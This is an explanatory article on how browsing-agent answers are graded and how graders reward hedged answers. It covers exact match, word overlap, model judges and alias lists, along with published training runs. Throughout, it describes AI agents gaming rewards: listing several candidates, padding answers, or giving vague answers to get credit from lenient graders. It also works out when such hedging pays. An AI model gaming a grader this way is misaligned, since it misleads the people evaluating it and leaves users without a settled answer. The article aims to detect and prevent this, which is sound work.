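# Hedged and multi-candidate answers in browsing question rewards: how lenient model judges pay for them and how graders can stop it

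## Browsing questions and how their answers are graded

A browsing question has a short answer that is hard to find on the web but easy to check once found. Developers of AI agents use such questions to measure how well an agent searches and to train it to search better. Both uses need a grader, a program that decides whether the agent's final answer matches a stored reference answer. In training, that decision sets the reward. This gives an agent that has narrowed its search to two possibilities an incentive to write down both, because a lenient grader may give full reward if one of them is correct. A grader strict enough to reject such an answer may also reject a correct answer that uses another name for the same thing.

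The best-known collection of browsing questions is BrowseComp, short for "Browsing Competition", which Jason Wei and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2025. It has 1,266 questions, and later training sets have copied its form. Inspect Evals' *BrowseComp*, the documentation of an open-source version of the test, gives an invented example that asks for a 1995 film. To find it, one has to work out who scored the last goal for the winner of the 1998 World Cup (Emmanuel Petit, for France), identify the actress he married two years later, confirm that she once played a character called Victoria, and check her credits for 1995. The stored answer is "La nouvelle tribu". Finding that title may require reading dozens of pages, but checking a proposed title takes a minute, and a grader that already has the reference answer does not need to search at all.

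That easy check makes the format attractive for training, but it compares names, and the same thing can have more than one name. A response that gave the film's title in English would identify the same film without sharing a word with the reference answer.

BrowseComp also asks the agent to state its confidence, so an unsure agent can report its doubt separately from its answer. The stated confidence does not affect whether the answer is graded as correct. It is used to calculate a separate measure, calibration error, which is the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. An agent scored only on accuracy therefore gains nothing by reporting low confidence, but it may gain something by naming a second possible answer.

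### One training step

In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues write that reinforcement learning for a search agent requires a set of questions, a means of verifying the answers, and an environment to search in. A training step starts when the model being trained, called the policy, receives a question. The policy repeatedly issues a query and reads the results until it writes a final answer. One attempt often takes hundreds of searches. Chen and colleagues put the search cost of training on the live web at $4,548, with 186 seconds of waiting per attempt, compared with $17.52 and 0.8 seconds in a simulated search environment that they built.

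The grader then compares the final answer with the reference answer. In the simplest scheme, the reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This is an outcome reward, since it depends only on the final answer and not on how carefully the model searched.

GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, is a common way of turning these rewards into a change in the policy. The policy answers the same question several times, and GRPO scores each response against the others in its group. If the rewards in the group are r₁ to r_G, the score of response i, known as its advantage, is

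advantage of i = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

The update raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. Suppose the policy answers a question eight times and the grader accepts two of the responses. The group mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each accepted response has an advantage of about 1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58. If the grader accepts all eight, or none, every reward equals the mean and the question teaches the policy nothing in that step. (Some variants skip the division by the standard deviation. The sign of the advantage stays the same.)

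Nothing in this procedure checks the grader's verdict. After hundreds of searches, the model's answer receives a single score of 0 or 1. If the grader gives a 1 to an answer that names two places, the update makes similar answers more likely, just as it would for a correct answer.

### Five responses to one question

Take a question that asks for a particular stadium, with the reference answer "Sun Life Stadium". The building, just north of Miami, opened in 1987 as Joe Robbie Stadium and has changed its name several times since; it became Sun Life Stadium in 2010. The Orange Bowl was a different stadium, in Miami itself, which the city demolished in 2008. Five attempts at the question end in these responses:

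- (A) "Sun Life Stadium"
- (B) "Joe Robbie Stadium"
- (C) "Joe Robbie Stadium, later called Sun Life Stadium"
- (D) "Sun Life Stadium or the Orange Bowl"
- (E) "a football stadium near Miami"

If the question asks for the place rather than the name it had on some date, responses A, B and C should all earn the reward. Response B uses an alias, which is another name for the entity in the reference answer. Response C gives two names but only one candidate, meaning a distinct entity offered as the answer, so any reader knows which building the agent means.

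Response D should get no reward. It is a hedged answer, offering two candidates where the question asks for one, so whoever asked still has to find out which is right. D is arguably worth more than a blank because it narrows the possibilities to two, and some reward rules give partial credit for that. But if the reward can only be 0 or 1, giving D credit means scoring it the same as A, even though only A settled the question. Response E should get no reward either. It is a vague answer, true of the reference answer but also of many other stadiums.

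A grader makes a false positive when it accepts a response that should earn no reward, such as D or E, and a false negative when it rejects one that should earn reward, such as B.

### Exact match, word overlap and model judges

The oldest method is exact string match. The grader usually puts the response and the reference answer into a standard form first, for instance by converting them to lower case and removing punctuation and articles, and then checks whether they are identical. Exact match is fast, takes little compute and gives the same verdict every time. Of the five responses, only A passes. Exact match correctly rejects D and E, but it also rejects B and C, which deserve the reward. A natural repair is to accept any response that contains the reference answer. This accepts C, but it also accepts D, because both contain the string "Sun Life Stadium", and it still rejects B. The grader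 needs to know a fact about buildings in Florida to tell C from D, and comparing characters cannot supply it.

Word overlap grades an answer by degree of similarity instead of yes or no. Precision is the share of words in the response that also occur in the reference answer, and recall is the share of words in the reference answer that also occur in the response. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), which is high only when both are high. Response D has six words without its article, and three of them match, so its precision is 0.5. Its recall is 1, which gives an F1 of 0.67. Response C has eight words, three of which match (the second "stadium" has no match in the reference answer), so its F1 is 0.55. Response B shares only the word "stadium" and gets 0.33, barely more than the vague Response E, which gets 0.29. The hedged answer, D, therefore scores higher than B and C, the two valid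 answers that use the older name. Any pass mark low enough to accept B also accepts D, and a policy rewarded with raw F1 can game it by adjusting which words it uses and how many.

| Response | Should earn reward | Exact match | Word-overlap F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the reference answer | yes | accepts | 1.00 |
| B: an alias | yes | rejects | 0.33 |
| C: two names, one place | yes | rejects | 0.55 |
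| D: two places | no | rejects | 0.67 |
| E: a vague answer | no | rejects | 0.29 |

A model judge is a language model that compares a response with the reference answer and returns a verdict, which in BrowseComp is either CORRECT or INCORRECT. Unlike the string methods, it can use background knowledge. A judge that has learned the stadium's history can correctly accept A, B and C and reject D and E. But a judge that does not connect the two names may reject B, and one instructed only to look for the reference answer in the response may accept D, so the wording of the instructions matters a lot. A model judge's mistakes are also harder to predict than those of exact match, where anyone can work out the verdict from the rule.

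Implementations of BrowseComp use different judges. In the Inspect Evals version, the model under test grades its own answers unless the user names another judge. Self-grading is less circular because the judge sees the reference answer, but a model that does not know an alias for the answer when searching will not know it when grading either. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 lists a separate, older model, Claude Opus 4.7, as the BrowseComp grader.

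It is hard to say how much such a choice changes a BrowseComp score. The same system card cites a finding about DRACO, a benchmark in which a judge grades long research reports against expert rubrics. Changing the judge can shift absolute DRACO scores by 10 to 25 points without changing how the systems rank. I would not apply those figures to BrowseComp, because a judge has far less discretion when grading a short answer against a single reference.

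### Grader errors at scores above 90%

Most of the models OpenAI first tested on BrowseComp failed almost all of its questions. Inspect Evals lists the original scores as 0.6% for GPT-4o without browsing, 1.9% for GPT-4o with browsing, and 9.9% for o1, an early reasoning model. The exception was Deep Research, an OpenAI agent built for long web searches, which solved about half of the questions in Wei and colleagues' tests. By autumn 2026, the top scores were above 90%. OpenAI's September 2026 launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 91.5% for that model and does not name a BrowseComp grader. The model card on Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page reports 91.2% for that model, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Teams of agents score slightly higher. Steel.dev's leaderboard lists 92.2% for four cooperating agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic reached 93.6% with ten agents running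 a pre-release configuration of Claude Opus 5.

A score of 91.5% leaves about 108 of the 1,266 questions wrong. One percentage point is about 13 questions, and the gaps between the leaders are smaller than that. Claude Opus 5 has 90.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol has 90.4%, a difference of about five questions, so a few different verdicts could reverse their order. Anthropic took its competitors' figures from published results instead of grading their answers itself. Settings other than the grader can also shift scores by this much. Steel.dev reports that Kimi K3 drops from 91.2% to 90.4% when it runs without a method for condensing its earlier context.

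A few changed verdicts can alter a published score. Anthropic revised a system card to lower the best single-agent score of an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, from 83.97% to 83.73% after finding that the model had solved three more of the 1,266 questions in an unintended way. The grader had not misread those answers.

The effect of a grader's errors on a score is easy to work out. Let p be the true share of correct responses, n the share of correct responses that the grader rejects, and f the share of incorrect responses that it accepts. The measured score is then

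p(1 − n) + (1 − p)f.

Suppose, for illustration, that both error rates are 3%. An agent that is right 92% of the time gets a measured score of 89.5%. The grader has rejected about 35 correct responses and accepted about 3 incorrect ones, so roughly a quarter of the agent's 133 apparent failures are the grader's mistakes. Those failures would fairly often mislead someone studying them to learn what the agent still cannot do.

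For a weak agent, the same grader errs in the other direction and overstates its accuracy. If the agent is right 10% of the time, its measured score is 12.4%, because there are many incorrect responses to accept by mistake and few correct ones to reject. Training on hard questions is similar, since the policy fails most of its attempts. More than one in five rewarded responses would be wrong, even though the grader gives the right verdict 97% of the time.

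## Why listing several candidates earns reward

If a judge tends to accept any response that contains the reference answer, an agent can make a false positive more likely by listing more candidates. It could not exploit a judge that wrongly accepts 3% of incorrect responses at random, because no way of answering makes that error more likely. Whether listing several candidates increases the expected reward depends on how evenly the probability of being right is spread across the agent's candidates and on how often the judge accepts a hedged answer.

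### The expected reward of a list

Suppose an agent has finished searching and still has several candidate answers. Let p₁ be the probability that its best candidate is right, p₂ the probability for the second best, and so on. If the agent submits only the best one, and the judge accepts every correct single answer, the expected reward is p₁.

If the agent lists its best k candidates instead, the chance that the list contains the right one is p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ, since only one of them can be right. The judge may still reject the list. Let a be the judge's acceptance rate for hedged answers, meaning the share of lists containing the right candidate that it marks correct. The expected reward of listing is then

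a × (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ),

and listing beats committing when

a > p₁ / (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ).

An agent might have five candidate answers whose probabilities of being correct are 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.05, which leaves a 0.40 chance that none of them is right.

| Candidates named | Chance that one is right | Listing pays if the judge accepts more than | Expected reward if the judge accepts half |
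|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | (committing) | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 57% | 0.175 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 44% | 0.225 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 36% | 0.275 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 33% | 0.30 |

Committing to one answer earns 0.20 and naming all five earns 0.60a, so the full list earns more once the judge accepts more than a third of hedged answers. The first row assumes, as above, that the judge always accepts a correct single answer. If the judge rejects half of all hedged answers, the full list still earns 1.5 times as much as committing.

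The table also uses the same acceptance rate for every list length, so an agent that hedges does best by listing every candidate it has. Real judges probably reject long lists more often than short ones, which would favour short lists. If a judge accepted 80% of pairs and 20% of lists of five, a pair would earn 0.28 and a list of five 0.12.

False negatives make hedging more attractive. If the judge rejects one in ten correct answers given alone, perhaps because it does not recognise an alias, committing to one answer earns only 0.18. The threshold for the full list then falls to 30%, if the judge treats lists as before.

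An agent could also admit that it does not know, but it would earn no outcome reward for doing so. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), a study of how models solve science benchmarks, conjectures that guessing and then verifying the guess always beats giving up when the reward checks only the final answer. The study does not test this with a training run, and it concerns single guesses, not lists.

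A policy can learn to list candidates without working out this arithmetic. If it names several candidates in some attempts, by chance or by habit, and the judge rewards those attempts more often than attempts that commit to one answer, the GRPO update makes listing more likely. If the policy never lists candidates, the update has no listing to reinforce, so the result also depends on how the model answers when training starts.

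A lenient judge also removes the agent's incentive to finish a search. If the judge accepts any list containing the right candidate, the agent in the example earns 0.60 by naming all five. If it checked the five and named only the right one, it would still earn 0.60. The extra checking increases the reward only if it turns up a sixth candidate, even though it provides most of the search's value to the person asking the question.

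### Why hard questions make it worse

An agent that is nearly sure of its answer has little to gain from adding a second. If it gives Sun Life Stadium a probability of 0.90 and the Orange Bowl 0.05, adding the Orange Bowl raises the expected reward only if the judge accepts more than about 95% of hedged answers. If the agent has five equally likely candidates, naming them all raises the expected reward at any acceptance rate above 20%. For k equally likely candidates, the threshold is 1/k.

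Browsing questions are hard by design, and developers often select the harder ones for training. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, had their policy attempt each candidate training question 256 times. They kept only the questions from the harder of their two data sources that it answered correctly in 2.5% to 10% of attempts. This filter removes questions that teach the policy nothing, but it also selects questions on which the policy gives up little reward by hedging. If a single answer is right 5% of the time and a list includes the right answer 15% of the time, the list earns more reward on average when the judge accepts more than a third of the lists that contain the right answer.

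GRPO adds to the effect because it scores each response against the rest of its group. Suppose that in a group of eight, seven attempts commit to wrong answers and one lists several candidates and earns the reward. The group mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the hedged answer has an advantage of about 2.65. On an easy question, where six of the seven committed attempts also earn the reward, the same hedged answer has an advantage of only 0.38. GRPO therefore reinforces hedging seven times as strongly on the hard question, and the ratio is the same in variants that don't divide by the standard deviation.

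Such lopsided groups may not be rare. All eight attempts come from the same policy, so they will often favour the same candidate. When that candidate is wrong, every attempt that commits to it fails, and a hedged answer that includes the right name may be the only one that earns reward.

### Four ways to avoid committing

The simplest form is a flat list that favors no candidate, such as Response D, "Sun Life Stadium or the Orange Bowl". The derivation above applies to it directly.

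A second form gives a main answer with a fallback, such as "Sun Life Stadium, or failing that the Orange Bowl". This can be a better choice than a flat list. Suppose the judge always accepts the response when the main answer is right, and accepts it at some rate b when only a fallback is right. In the five-candidate example, a main answer with four fallbacks then has an expected reward of 0.20 + 0.40b, which is never less than the 0.20 for giving the main answer alone. Even if the judge accepts only one right fallback in ten, the expected reward rises to 0.24. Fallbacks can lower the expected reward only if they sometimes cause the judge to reject a right main answer. If that happens one time in ten, the expected reward is 0.18 + 0.40b, which is still higher than for the main answer alone when b exceeds 5%.

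A vague answer, such as Response E, "a football stadium near Miami", names no candidate, but it can be very likely to be true after little searching. If it has a 0.90 chance of being true of the reference answer, it earns more reward on average than a committed answer with a 0.20 chance of being correct, as long as the judge accepts more than 22% of vague answers that are true.

The last form is a long explanation that recounts the search and names every candidate, with or without a definite conclusion. A grader that only checks whether the reference answer appears anywhere in the response will accept it if any candidate is correct. Many training setups limit this by grading only the text inside a marked answer field, as Wan and colleagues do. The policy can then gain from a long explanation only by putting it inside that field.

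### Training against word matching

In *ZEROSEARCH*, Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained search agents with a language model in place of the search engine. In preliminary runs with what they call an exact-match reward, the policy tended to write excessively long answers, which they interpreted as a way to raise the chance of including the right one. In their published instructions, they ask the model to answer without detailed illustration, so the long answers went against those instructions if the preliminary runs used them.

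Sun and colleagues evaluate answers by strict exact match, which cannot reward padding. Long answers would make sense under the looser rule that accepts any response containing the reference answer. The paper does not explain this discrepancy or report how long the answers became.

Sun and colleagues then changed the reward to word-overlap F1, under which every superfluous word lowers precision. That removes the gain from very long lists, but a short list can still pay. If two candidates have equally many words and no words in common, a response naming both has an F1 of 0.67 when one of them is right. In the five-candidate example, naming the top two would earn 0.35 × 0.67, or about 0.23, compared with 0.20 for committing. Naming all five would earn 0.20, no more than committing. (These sums ignore any credit for words that a wrong candidate shares with the reference answer.)

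*MASKSEARCH* (Wu, Guan and colleagues, 2025) trained models to fill in words missing from Wikipedia passages by searching for them, and compared three rewards for the final answer. The first was word recall alone, which does not fall when a response contains extra words. With this reward, the policy learned to add a lot of irrelevant information. Its answers grew much longer, and they did notably worse when a model judge assessed them.

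The second reward kept recall and subtracted a penalty for length. With L for the length of the response and R for the length of the reference answer, it was

recall − 0.2 × min(max(log₂(L / 8R), 0), 4).

The logarithm is zero when the response is exactly eight times as long as the reference answer, and negative when it is shorter. The formula replaces negative values with zero, so a response up to eight times the reference's length receives no penalty. Beyond that, each doubling in length adds 0.2 to the penalty, up to a maximum of 0.8 at 128 times the reference's length. A response of any length that contains the whole reference answer therefore still earns at least 0.2.

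The penalty-free allowance leaves room for many candidates when the correct answer is short. "Sun Life Stadium" has three words, so a response can use 24 words without penalty, enough for eight stadiums with three-word names. An agent with the five candidates above could name them all without penalty and get full recall whenever one was right. Its expected reward would be at least 0.60, as much as it would get from a judge that accepted every hedged answer. Going from eight names to sixteen would reduce the reward by 0.2, so it would help only if the extra eight raised the chance of including the right one by more than 0.2.

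Consistent with this, Wu and colleagues observed that the penalty shortened answers substantially, but the policy could still exploit the reward by listing several candidates within the limit. They do not give a count of these answers.

### Training against a model judge

Wu and colleagues' third reward was a 0-or-1 verdict from a model judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. It beat the two recall-based rewards by 34.71 and 19.48 points. They adopted it and wrote that it effectively addressed reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in a reward.

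The gains are large enough to show that a model judge is a much better training signal than word recall. They are weaker evidence about hedging, because they were measured by a Qwen 72B judge, apparently the same model that had supplied the reward. If that judge accepted hedged answers, it would have rewarded them in training and then counted them as correct in the evaluation. Wu and colleagues' main results do not resolve this either, because they report word recall, which does not fall when a response names extra candidates.

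Wan and colleagues made a similar comparison with a browsing agent that searched the live web. They trained one version on word-overlap F1 and another on verdicts from Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model. Gemini-2.5-Flash, a stronger model from the same family, then graded both on 1,176 questions from ten benchmarks, including BrowseComp. The version trained on verdicts did much better, though the paper shows the difference only as learning curves. Its headline improvement, from 61.40% to 71.07% correct, also reflects a different training algorithm, better training data and more lenient handling of formatting errors at test time.

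The F1 scores that Wan and colleagues list make the result plausible, because a policy trained on such rewards learns partly from noise. For a composer born on 2 June 1943, the wrong answer "June 3, 1943" scores 0.67, the same as Response D in the stadium example. For an island with a population of 56000, the correct answer "56,000" scores 0.

Wan and colleagues checked the cheap judge against the stronger one and found that the two agreed on 97.62% of 1,176 answers. They read the 28 disagreements and attributed 24 to one judge or the other being too strict and only four to the cheap judge being too lenient. This suggests that the cheap judge is reliable on ordinary answers, but an agreement rate cannot reveal mistakes that two related models share, and they do not report how many of the answers were hedged. Their printed evaluation prompt does include an instruction to mark uncertain answers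 incorrect, so a policy that had learned to hedge openly should have lost points under it if the judge followed the instruction.

Neither study counted hedged answers during training, and a limited search found no published run that did so for a browsing agent trained on a model judge's verdicts. The claim that such training increases hedging therefore rests on the expected-reward calculation and on training runs with other kinds of grader.

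### Similar behaviour in other tasks

The most detailed account of a policy that learned to name several possibilities comes from video search. *CoRe* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model at TikTok that rewrites users' search queries, taking into account the last video they watched. Its reward came from the model that scores each video's relevance to a query. A rewrite earned more reward when it raised the scores of videos people had clicked on relative to those they had ignored.

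During a pilot, the rewriter began adding clauses that mentioned several things the user might have meant. The relevance model slightly favoured queries that shared words with a video's content, and the clicked videos tended to cover more topics than the ignored ones, so naming more topics raised the scores of the clicked videos while barely changing those of the others. A limit of 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) on each rewrite hid part of the problem, because the relevance model scored only the text up to the limit and a rewrite that ran past it was not penalised. The reward kept improving, and the engineers noticed the problem only because they were also tracking length.

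Wen and colleagues added a small penalty for rewrites longer than 25 tokens and another for hitting the limit. With the published settings, a rewrite that hits the limit loses only about 3% of its reward. They trained the model twice on the same week of data, with and without the penalties. The penalties reduced the average length by 17%, from 27.56 to 22.89 tokens, and the share of rewrites that hit the limit from 82% to 38%. A mild penalty can evidently change a policy's behavior considerably, presumably because training compares rewrites with one another, so small differences in reward determine which one is favored. The average score of the clicked videos rose from 0.374 to 0.394 with the penalties, which fits less well with the explanation that the extra clauses had inflated it.

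The relevance model in this case favoured shared words, which is closer to word recall than to a careful reader's judgement. The case shows that a policy can learn to hedge without being told to. It does not show how often a model judge would reward hedging, because the relevance model was not a language model comparing an answer with a reference.

Listing several answers also earned reward in emotion recognition, under a different kind of grader. *AffectGPT-R1* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to describe the emotions of people in videos in its own words. The reward grouped synonyms and ignored repetitions, so a redundant word did not lower the reward, while an additional emotion might match the reference. The model began to produce long lists of emotion words. Lian and colleagues tried three penalties based on the number of words beyond the number in the reference. All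 three stopped the long lists, and the model's score fell only slightly, from 68.39 to between 67.44 and 68.05. Treating synonyms as one answer was sensible, just as it is sensible to count two names for one stadium as one candidate, but the original reward penalized extra wrong answers too little.

*LongTraceRL* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tried to prevent enumeration in advance. It trained models to answer questions that require following a chain of facts through very long documents. A model judge decided whether the final answer was correct, and a second reward measured how many of the entities in the chain, such as people and places, appeared in the response. A model could raise the second reward by listing every entity it came across, so *LongTraceRL* gave that reward only when the final answer was correct. In a comparison run, every response could earn it, which let an incorrect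 answer receive up to 0.3 out of 1. The average score over five benchmarks was 59.0 with the restriction and 57.1 without it.

Lin and colleagues interpret the lower score as a sign that the unrestricted reward pushed the model to list many entities, but their training curves make this uncertain. Responses under the unrestricted reward mentioned a smaller share of the right entities, whereas listing many entities successfully should have raised that share. They did not count how many entities the responses listed. A simpler explanation is that rewarding wrong answers weakened the incentive to find right ones.

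### How often agents add extra answers

Evaluations can show how common extra answers are, even if they cannot trace them to training. Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSearchQA*, built a benchmark of 900 difficult search questions. Some have a single answer and others ask for a complete set, such as all the countries that meet several conditions. A model judge matches each item in the response to the reference items, and the response then falls into one of four categories:

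- fully correct, with every right item and nothing else;
- fully incorrect, with no right item;
- partially correct, with some of the right items but not all, a category that exists only for set questions;
- correct with extraneous answers, with every right item and at least one wrong one.

Gupta and colleagues describe the last category as hedging. In one example, the question is who won the 1994 World Cup, and the agent answers "Brazil and Italy", naming both finalists when only Brazil is correct. In another, the agent gives the capital of Australia as "Canberra or Sydney". Both answers are flat lists, which count as failures on the benchmark's single-answer questions.

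Google's Gemini Deep Research Agent gave correct answers with extra items on 10.30% of the questions, and OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro did so on 8.12%. Weaker systems often have lower rates, such as 1.89% for Claude 4.5 Haiku. A response counts only if it contains every right item, which weak systems seldom manage, so their low rates don't show that they add fewer wrong items. A fairer measure is the share of responses with every right item that also contained wrong ones. The last column of the table gives this share, calculated from the published rates.

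| System | Fully correct | Correct with extra items | Share of complete responses with extra items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research Agent | 66.09% | 10.30% | 13% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 65.18% | 8.12% | 11% |
| o3 Deep Research | 44.24% | 11.74% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.92% | 5.90% | 19% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 12.78% | 1.89% | 13% |

By this measure, Claude 4.5 Haiku adds wrong items about as often as Gemini Deep Research Agent, but Haiku's figure comes from only about 17 responses. These are all older systems, and newer ones may behave differently.

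The rates are not a clean measure of hedging because they include the set questions, where a wrong extra answer may be an honest mistake. An agent that lists the planets and adds Pluto may be wrong about Pluto. In another of Gupta and colleagues' examples, an agent is asked which US states border Maine and answers New Hampshire and Vermont. Only New Hampshire does, but the agent may not have added Vermont to improve its odds. Gupta and colleagues do not report separate rates for single-answer questions, where a second candidate is much harder to explain as an honest mistake about how many answers there are.

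A result from Gupta and colleagues suggests how much an agent could gain by listing more of the answers it finds. When they drew eight samples per question instead of one, the share of fully correct responses rose from 67.18% to 85.71%. They do not say how they combined the samples. If a question counted as solved when any of the eight was right, the agent could often find the right answer to questions that a single attempt missed. For questions with one answer, listing all eight results would then earn more reward than a single attempt if the judge accepted more than about 78% of the lists that contained the right answer. That threshold is far higher than the one in three in the five-candidate example because this agent's single attempts are already right about two times in three.

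## Deciding when two names denote the same answer

To penalise a response for giving a second candidate, a grader must be able to distinguish it from a second name for the same answer. In the stadium example, responses C and D each contain two names, but only D's names refer to different buildings. A grader can check whether names match in three steps, starting with the one that takes the least computation. It converts the response and the reference answer to a standard form and compares them, then looks for the response in a list of accepted names, and finally passes anything still unmatched to a trained classifier or a model judge.

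### Normalising the string

Exact match begins with normalisation, which converts text to a standard form. *SPADER* (2026), a training method for questions with several answers, makes the usual changes to case, punctuation and articles. It also collapses repeated spaces and uses a single form for characters that computers can store in more than one way.

Normalisation is enough when an agent copies the stored name from a page. *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* (2026) checks stored answers in the HotpotQA question set against their supporting documents. Apart from yes/no questions, a case-insensitive search missed the answer in only 34 of 84,966 cases, and better normalisation would have recovered all 34. But HotpotQA's question writers worked from those documents, whereas an agent on the open web may land on a page that uses another name.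 Normalisation can't connect "Joe Robbie Stadium" with "Sun Life Stadium", or even "Mt. Everest" with "Mount Everest".

*SPADER* uses string matching to reward entities that turn up in search results. It tolerates missed matches because they mostly lower rewards rather than inflate them, and because attempts at the same question often share them, so attempts in a group can still be compared. The second reason is weaker for final answers. If the reference answer is "Sun Life Stadium", exact match rewards an attempt that ends in that name but not one that ends in "Joe Robbie Stadium", another name for the same stadium.

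### Looking the name up in an alias list

The usual fix is to store several accepted names with each question. Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber (2021) made this a general method in *What's in a Name?*, though one of their three datasets, TriviaQA, already included aliases from Wikipedia. They looked up each stored answer in Freebase, a large entity database that Google has since closed, and added every name in its alias field. For example, they list Joe Robbie Stadium, Pro Player Park, Pro Player Stadium, Dolphins Stadium and Land Shark Stadium as aliases for Sun Life Stadium.

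A match with any name on the list counts. If A is the set of accepted names and EM(s, a) is 1 when response s equals name a after normalisation and 0 otherwise, the score is

EM(s, A) = the largest EM(s, a) for any a in A.

*Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) gives this same rule as a representative reward for training search agents. A longer list can therefore raise a score but not lower it. The table shows how much longer lists raised scores for Si and colleagues, who used the Wikipedia aliases for TriviaQA.

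| Dataset | Accepted names per question, before and after | Score with original answers | Score with aliases | Score with aliases, after training with aliases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 1.74 → 13.04 | 34.9% | 36.4% | 37.2% |
| TriviaQA | 1.00 → 14.03 | 49.9% | 54.7% | 55.9% |
| SQuAD | 1.00 → 5.60 | 18.9% | 19.6% | 18.9% |

TriviaQA gained the most because 93% of its answers are entities. In a separate comparison on TriviaQA, aliases from Wikipedia raised the score from 49.31% to 54.13%, while those from Freebase raised it to 51.75%.

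The last column comes from a model that Si and colleagues trained, without reinforcement learning, to pick answers out of retrieved passages. The aliases let them count more passages as containing the answer. On Natural Questions, this raised the score from 34.9% to 35.8% even under the original, stricter scoring. Under that scoring, the TriviaQA score barely changed and the SQuAD score fell.

They then checked by hand whether the extra names were valid. Of 150 test answers that became correct only through an alias, 145 really were correct. The training passages were less reliable. Of 50 newly accepted passages per dataset, 48 were right for Natural Questions, 41 for TriviaQA and 31 for SQuAD. The test answers came from a model trying to answer the question, whereas a passage could qualify just by containing an alias. The low error rate on test answers also comes from models that had no incentive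 to exploit mistakes in the lists, whereas a policy rewarded for matching a list does.

Many training questions still have no such list. *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* covers 169,615 questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and only 4.57% of them have more than one accepted answer.

### Rules from quiz contests

Alias lists contain only the names that someone has collected. Human quiz contests have long had to rule on unexpected answers, and *CFMatch* (Li, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) adapts their rules to grade machines' answers. It draws on National Academic Quiz Tournaments (an American organiser of school and college contests), the television quiz *Jeopardy!* and a 2020 contest for question-answering systems.

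The result is a set of seven rules. A widely recognised alias counts, so "Katherine Maria Mulgrew" matches "Kate Mulgrew", but "Department of Mobile Vehicles" is not a valid expansion of "DMV". Dates and numbers must be as exact as the question requires. A response may leave out detail if it keeps what identifies the answer, so "Alexander Fleming" matches "Scottish physician Alexander Fleming", but "The Late Show" does not match "The Late Late Show with James Corden". A response may also add detail, such as "August 3, 2009" for "2009", but "beetle and formicidae" fails for "beetle" because it adds another insect family. Under the remaining rules, shared words don't prove equivalence, inaccurate descriptions are wrong, and a correct answer may be missing from the reference list.

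Li and colleagues hand-graded a model's answers to 1,688 questions about cause and effect to see where existing grading methods fell short. Exact match rejected 102 correct answers, including "12 noon" for "12 PM". Word-overlap F1 disagreed with the human verdict 303 times with a pass mark of 0.3, 51 times at 0.5 and 100 times at 0.7. A small language model trained to compare answers disagreed 702 times, often because it treated related words such as "Wednesday" and "Thursday" as equivalent. Exact match probably did better here than it would on names, because many of these questions have answers such as "more" or "less".

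CFMatch is a classifier smaller than one megabyte, which its developers combined with word overlap. They trained it partly on 4,234 examples that GPT-4 wrote to fit the rules. *PEDANTS* (Li, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) describes its successor, which first predicts the question type and the applicable rule, then judges the answer using both predictions and word overlap. It can therefore reach different verdicts on answers with the same overlap score. "Joseph Biden" has an F1 of 0.5 against "Joe Biden", as does "2021" against "Jan 20, 2021", but the first is a correct answer to a "who" question and the second is an incomplete answer to a "when" question.

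PEDANTS grades 10,000 answers in about a minute on an ordinary processor. In the same comparison, GPT-4 was more accurate but took 140 minutes and cost about $120. The small classifier lacks knowledge of the world. For words that were not in its training data, it relies on something close to word overlap, so it would probably reject Response B unless the older name was on the list.

### Asking a model whether the answers are equivalent

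Li and colleagues found that, of 14 papers from 2022 to 2024 that trained question-answering models, 12 graded answers with exact match or F1 and one used GPT-4. Model judges have since taken over much of this grading. GAIA, a test of general AI assistants, has its own near-exact string match, but *DAGent* (2026), a research agent, replaces it with a model judge that uses a short prompt to decide whether the two answers are equivalent.

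Replacing exact match with a model judge can change scores greatly when models answer in sentences. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) reports a gap of up to 81.9 points between the two methods, for one model's answers on HotpotQA. Comparison with human verdicts indicated that exact match was undercounting correct answers, rather than that the judge was too generous.

DAGent's prompt doesn't define "equivalent". The prompt in *Search More, Think Less* (2026) is more specific. Under it, the judge must decide whether both answers refer to the same entity, considering aliases, abbreviations and alternative names. The prompt also requires the response to be a specific entity name, which rules out a category or description such as Response E.

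The judge prompt in *Return or Revise?* (Kashani Motlagh, Gwinnup and colleagues, 2026) goes further. The judge receives the question, the list of accepted aliases and the response, and decides whether the response is equivalent to one accepted answer. It may allow other aliases, abbreviations, date formats and phrases that contain the answer. It must refuse credit for related entities, partial overlaps, broader or narrower answers and unsupported elaborations. The verdict is "equivalent", "not equivalent", "ambiguous" or "invalid", and only "equivalent" earns credit. The judge must also record the alias it matched, which would let an auditor see which verdicts relied on the list.

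Two judges using this prompt agreed on about 96.5% of answers, and the second judge's acceptance rate was 2.4 to 2.6 percentage points lower. A human annotator who graded 960 answers agreed with the first judge less often, on 93.2% of first drafts and 91.6% of revised answers. The human-graded sample had a different mix of questions and only one annotator, so the lower agreement may partly reflect the sample or the annotator's mistakes.

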